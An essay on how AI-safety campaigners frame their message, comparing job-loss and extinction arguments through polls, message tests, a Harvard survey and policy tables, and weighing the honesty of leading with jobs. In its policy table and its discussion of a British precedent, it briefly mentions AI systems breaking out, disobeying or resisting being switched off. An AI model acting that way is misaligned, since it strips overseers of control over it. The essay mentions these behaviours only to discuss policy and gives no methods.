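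Some people whose main fear is extinction have come to the same view. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, says in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First says people feel the everyday harms now, but that this "doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet", the rogue AI in the *Terminator* films.

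The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of the most advanced AI worldwide, rejects this approach. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI says that other organisations already make the moderate case, that many of their staff privately agree with MIRI, and that audiences are numb to ordinary politics and "know when they're being manipulated". It also argues that its demands are so drastic that only the full argument could justify them, and it expects politicians who don't understand the danger to bargain any strong law down into an ineffective one.

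ControlAI, a nonprofit that briefs legislators about extinction, also states the risk plainly. Gabriel Alfour, who devised its plan, writes in *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* that "Persuasion is literally the easiest step", because people already care about staying alive. He thinks most people haven't heard about the danger. By early 2026, after more than 150 briefings, 112 British lawmakers had supported the campaign. A commenter on his essay counted only 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among them, and pointed out that 33 had signed another recent motion on AI. Another thought that information might be enough to win a signature on a vague statement, but not to pass a law that costs companies money.

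Plain talk about losing control of AI has at least become possible in both American parties. *Best practices already exist* (2026) reports that 39 members of Congress, 18 Republicans and 21 Democrats, had publicly discussed loss of control or AI with general human abilities by mid-2026.

But people who speak bluntly about extinction still appeal to authority. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, MIRI's president, Nate Soares, suggests asking dismissive people what they think they know that the Nobel laureates and the heads of the AI companies don't. Alfour says the evidence he shares most often is the 2023 expert statement on extinction. Citing experts may work with legislators, but someone who distrusts credentials will hear it as a demand to defer. A speaker can instead describe an event such as the Hugging Face break-in and still be blunt about extinction.

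Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, opposes both strategies in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. Transformer reports that he sees expert credibility and the public's broad, mild support for regulation as the best assets of people worried about AI safety, and fears that a badly run popular movement could ruin both. He also expects popular demands, such as a halt to data centres, to crowd catastrophic risk out of legislation. His approach would have little to offer audiences who distrust experts, since it leaves the matter to those experts. But the danger of crowding out is real whether or not audiences trust experts.

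### What people agree with and what they act on

The evidence is mixed. In the September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, which suggests that few would disbelieve a plain warning. But in the Seismic Foundation's test, messages about existential risk came last among those tested.

The results are compatible because the questions differ. Quinnipiac asked about one danger, and it is easy to answer "somewhat concerned". In the Seismic test, people had to choose which messages would make them most likely to act. A mother could be very concerned about extinction, her son's chatbot and her own job. She would belong to the 73%, but she might still pick the message about extinction as the one least likely to make her call her representative. If everyone were like her, everyone would be concerned about extinction, and the message about it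 would still rank last.

She may also not know what a call would achieve. A hearing about a data centre has a date and ends in a vote, but there is no such hearing about superintelligence. Sherman thinks the task is less to persuade people that superintelligence is bad than to persuade them "that they can make a difference". This casts doubt on Alfour's view that information is what's missing, at least among the American public in late 2026. Most people there already say they are concerned, but they lack something to do about it.

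A British trial had similar results, though it gives less support to the job-loss argument. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology entrepreneur, describes an experiment by the research group Social Change Lab, which measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act on various AI harms after reading about them. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, job loss scored 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The scores are relative, so 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people would act. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

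Some people do act on a plain warning about catastrophic risk. ControlAI (2026) reports that more than 30,000 people in the United States and the United Kingdom used its tools to send lawmakers over 160,000 messages about extinction from superintelligence. It doesn't report how many people saw the appeal, so we can't compare the response rate with that of a message about jobs.

For someone who cares mainly about catastrophe, the value of a message depends on how many people act and on whether what they ask for would reduce catastrophic risk. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 people who hear about jobs write to a representative, and that 10 of every 1,000 who hear about extinction do. If only one in ten of the letters about jobs asks for something that would also reduce catastrophic risk, the message about jobs yields 5 useful letters and the message about extinction yields 10. If half of them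 do, the message about jobs yields 25. These figures are invented, and no study has measured what share of the letters about jobs would be useful in this way.

### Whether one worry crowds out another

Critics have long complained that extinction warnings distract people from present harms, such as biased software and misinformation, and that this suits the technology companies. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether the warnings distract people in three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first and third experiments included only Americans, and half of the 3,000 people in the second were British.

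Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in style. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely each outcome was and how large its impact would be. The table compares the ratings of people who read about existential risk with those of the control group.

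| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12, uncertain |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36, uncertain |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07, no clear effect |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42, borderline |
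| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11, no clear effect |

The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 in the second study. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and because a few of so many tests will look significant by chance, they corrected for the number of tests. After the correction, the result just missed the usual threshold for significance. It also didn't replicate in the larger third study, where all groups rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

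On average, mentioning extinction doesn't seem to make people care less about jobs or misinformation, so a speaker who leads with jobs can bring up the larger danger without much fear of weakening the first point. But Hoes and Gilardi drew their samples from a website that pays people to answer surveys, and they don't report separate results for people who distrust experts. Such people might think less of a speaker who raised extinction, even if their worry about jobs stayed the same.

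Starting with everyday harms works only if reading about jobs or bias makes people take catastrophe more seriously. Hoes and Gilardi's article gives estimates only for the headlines about existential risk, so it doesn't show whether this happens.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the study, argues that people should generally presume claims of distraction to be false. That goes too far, because although a person can easily hold two worries, legislators have limited time and a bill can carry only so many provisions. Leicht fears this kind of crowding out.

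### A public event at Harvard

In March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then spent about 35 minutes questioning him and raising counterarguments, after which the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, attendees anonymously estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe if companies carried on largely unimpeded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, reports the answers of the 89 people who completed both surveys.

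| Earlier familiarity with the subject | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Over half of the newcomers raised their estimates after hearing the argument in its bluntest form. This doesn't fit well with the idea that people shut out reminders of death. Trippenbach and colleagues applied that idea to this book, suggesting that its title would trigger most people's defences.

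However, the people most likely to be put off by that title probably didn't attend. Before Soares spoke, the typical attendee already put the risk at around 50%, compared with a median of 5% among the AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. And 93% of attendees already agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. The organisers had advertised mainly to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences and to a bookshop's mailing list. People who think professors are out of touch are unlikely to go to a talk at a university, so the study provides very little evidence of how they would react.

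The sample is also small. If 9 of 15 newcomers moved up, the true share among similar newcomers could be anywhere from about a third to more than four-fifths. Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second, and some of them may have left unimpressed. Those who stayed answered within minutes of the talk, when some may have felt they ought to agree. Nobody checked their views a month later or asked them to do anything about the risk.

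Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, tested four plain texts on 100 Americans, 20 of them friends and family. After reading for about three minutes, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risk. There was no control group, and Wilson asked people directly whether the text had changed their views, which encourages them to say yes. A story about gradually losing control of AI raised concern by an average of 1.88 points on a scale from −1 to 3, while a text about experts' fears raised it by 1.52. This comparison bears on how to be blunt with a distrustful audience, but with 25 readers for each text, the difference could easily be chance.

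### The policies each argument leads to

Job fears lead naturally to policies such as robot taxes, retraining and income support, which were among the choices Battiston and colleagues offered their participants. The extinction argument leads to different policies. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* calls for a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence, a licensing system for advanced AI, and a rule requiring companies to show, before they run an AI, that it won't use forbidden capabilities such as hacking.

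| Measure | Effect on workers | Effect on the risk of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Robot tax | Makes replacing people dearer and can pay for support | Little, and it gives the government a stake in AI's growth |
| Retraining and income support | Softens the loss of a job | None |
| A say in how employers use AI | Protects conditions and dignity | Little, unless it keeps a person able to stop the system |
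| Testing before release | Little, since a safe model can still replace a clerk | Catches some dangers early |
| Compulsory incident reports | Some, if they cover harm at work | Show how often systems break out or disobey |
| Power to shut systems down | Little | Central, if officials act in time |
| Licences for advanced development | May slow the replacement of workers | Limits who can build dangerous systems |
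| Ban on superintelligence | Prevents the most complete replacement of workers | Removes the main danger, if countries enforce it everywhere |

The arguments from job loss and catastrophic risk both support measures that slow or restrict AI, but only the job-loss argument supports compensating people for its effects. A worker with generous income support has been treated fairly but has no further reason to demand that anyone test a model. The job-loss argument is therefore more useful against catastrophic risk when people use it to demand control over AI rather than money.

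Trippenbach and colleagues list measures that could serve both purposes, including safety testing before release, independent audits, liability for harm, and protection for whistleblowers. But they derive this list from suicides linked to chatbots, not from job loss. People who hear that a chatbot harmed a child can easily see why such systems should be tested before release, and the same testing body could later look for more dangerous behaviour. Job loss is a much weaker argument for testing, because software that takes someone's job may be working exactly as its makers intended. So concern about children may carry over to catastrophic risk better than concern about jobs, and it did almost as well in their message test.

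They also warn that campaigns on everyday harms could win only age limits for chatbots or symbolic bans, or provoke the industry into dismissing AI risk as a moral panic.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* relies on a British precedent. After the teenager Molly Russell died, her father spoke publicly about the harmful content Instagram had shown her, and a coroner concluded that online content had contributed to her death. The Online Safety Act that followed gave platforms broad duties and a regulator to enforce them, and the government later extended it to AI chatbots. A narrow grievance produced a lasting institution that could grow. But it grew to cover more kinds of harmful content, which is quite different from checking whether an AI system would resist being switched off. The essay calls the bridge to the most advanced AI "unproven".

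American states have passed laws on both chatbots and catastrophic risk, without one kind clearly leading to the other. In its 2025 session, California's legislature approved rules for companion chatbots and SB 53, which Anthropic supported and which covers catastrophic risks and serious safety incidents. In July 2026, Illinois added a requirement for yearly independent audits. These laws passed during a period of public unease about AI, but nobody has shown that parents' anger about chatbots won votes for SB 53.

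People who agreed about the danger drew different lessons from an earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024 after legislators had weakened it. One of its drafters, a friend of Soares, concluded that a slightly milder bill might have passed. Soares concluded that the bill should have been more explicit about extinction, because critics took it for regulatory capture. He thinks it looks "fishy" when people who say they believe everyone will die ask for annual reports. He admits that both he and his friend read the veto as support for what they already thought. The gentler SB 53 passed a year later, which favours the friend's reading, at least if the aim is to pass something.

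Allies in a coalition may also disagree about what AI is. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes little cohesion among striking Hollywood writers, opponents of a data centre and researchers who study superintelligence. A commenter on *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* thinks the prevailing view on the left is now that AI is a scam that doesn't work. People who believe that can support limits on companies, but they will hear a warning that the same product might overpower humanity as advertising for the company.

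### Whether leading with jobs is honest

One commenter on *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* thought the arguments for extinction risk were wrong and refused to join a movement devoted only to it, but would gladly join one about visible harms. If that person spent a year campaigning about jobs, then learned that the organisers really aimed to halt advanced AI and had chosen jobs because the subject attracts recruits, they would have good reason to feel cheated.

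Leading with jobs is fair if the organisers believe the job-loss argument and have never hidden their larger fear of extinction. One way to check whether they believe it is to ask whether they would still want the measure if AI could never escape human control. Someone who would then drop a robot tax is using workers' worries without sharing them.

ControlAI has already faced this accusation from people who share its fear of extinction. A commenter on *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* called its earlier campaign against deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings of people) misleading, and guessed that ControlAI had run it in bad faith, mainly to slow AI down. Alfour denied that it was misleading, said that he had probably spent more time on the subject than his critic, and asked to see the case against it. Outsiders can't settle what ControlAI's motives were. But Alfour writes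 in his essay that the early campaigns, in which the group talked about extinction among many other things, were meant "to get things going funding-wise", which will be nearly enough to convince a suspicious reader.

The natural objection is that every campaign chooses what to emphasize. A doctor may warn a teenager that smoking stains the teeth, because teenagers ignore warnings about cancer, and nobody considers this dishonest. A campaigner who talks about jobs, knowing that people will act on that concern but not on extinction, seems to be doing the same thing. A speaker with only five minutes also has to leave something out.

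The comparison only partly holds. The doctor and the teenager want the same result, and the teenager can learn about cancer from the cigarette packet. A person who signs up to protect jobs may not want advanced AI halted, since a halt could also delay medicines or tools they value. The larger motive matters to them because it changes what they are helping to achieve. Choosing which true thing to say first is ordinary persuasion, but keeping quiet about a goal the listener might oppose takes away their chance to refuse.

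Alfour holds a stricter view, that people in AI policy who believe in the risk of extinction are dishonest unless they make that belief abundantly clear. This seems too demanding for a union official who thinks extinction is possible but spends every working day on layoffs. It is more reasonable for an organisation whose founders and donors are involved because of extinction risk, and such an organisation should say so on its website and when anyone asks.

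Blunt warnings can mislead people even when the speaker believes them. MIRI wants politicians to understand that building misaligned AI smarter than people "will kill everyone, including their children". MIRI believes this, but listeners who took it for the settled view of the field would feel misled when they learned how much researchers disagree.

Hiding a motive does more harm with an audience that already distrusts elites, because discovering it confirms what they suspected. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in a survey quoted by Transformer that for an outsider "it's difficult to know how much to trust stated motivations" in AI safety. One such discovery can also discredit honest campaigners elsewhere.

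Organisers can easily remedy this by being open about their own agenda. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* argues for building coalitions on shared concerns, such as concentrated power, while being clear about what the organisers themselves want. *The current AI strategic landscape* calls for a movement that includes everyone, but expresses "zero interest in pretending" to hold other people's politics. At a union meeting, a speaker could say, "I'm here about your jobs. I also think these companies may build something they can't control, and you can ask me about that too." The Engagious script is longer, but it also moves from jobs to catastrophe within one speech. Some listeners will dismiss the concern about losing control, but they will hear about it from the speaker rather than from an opponent.
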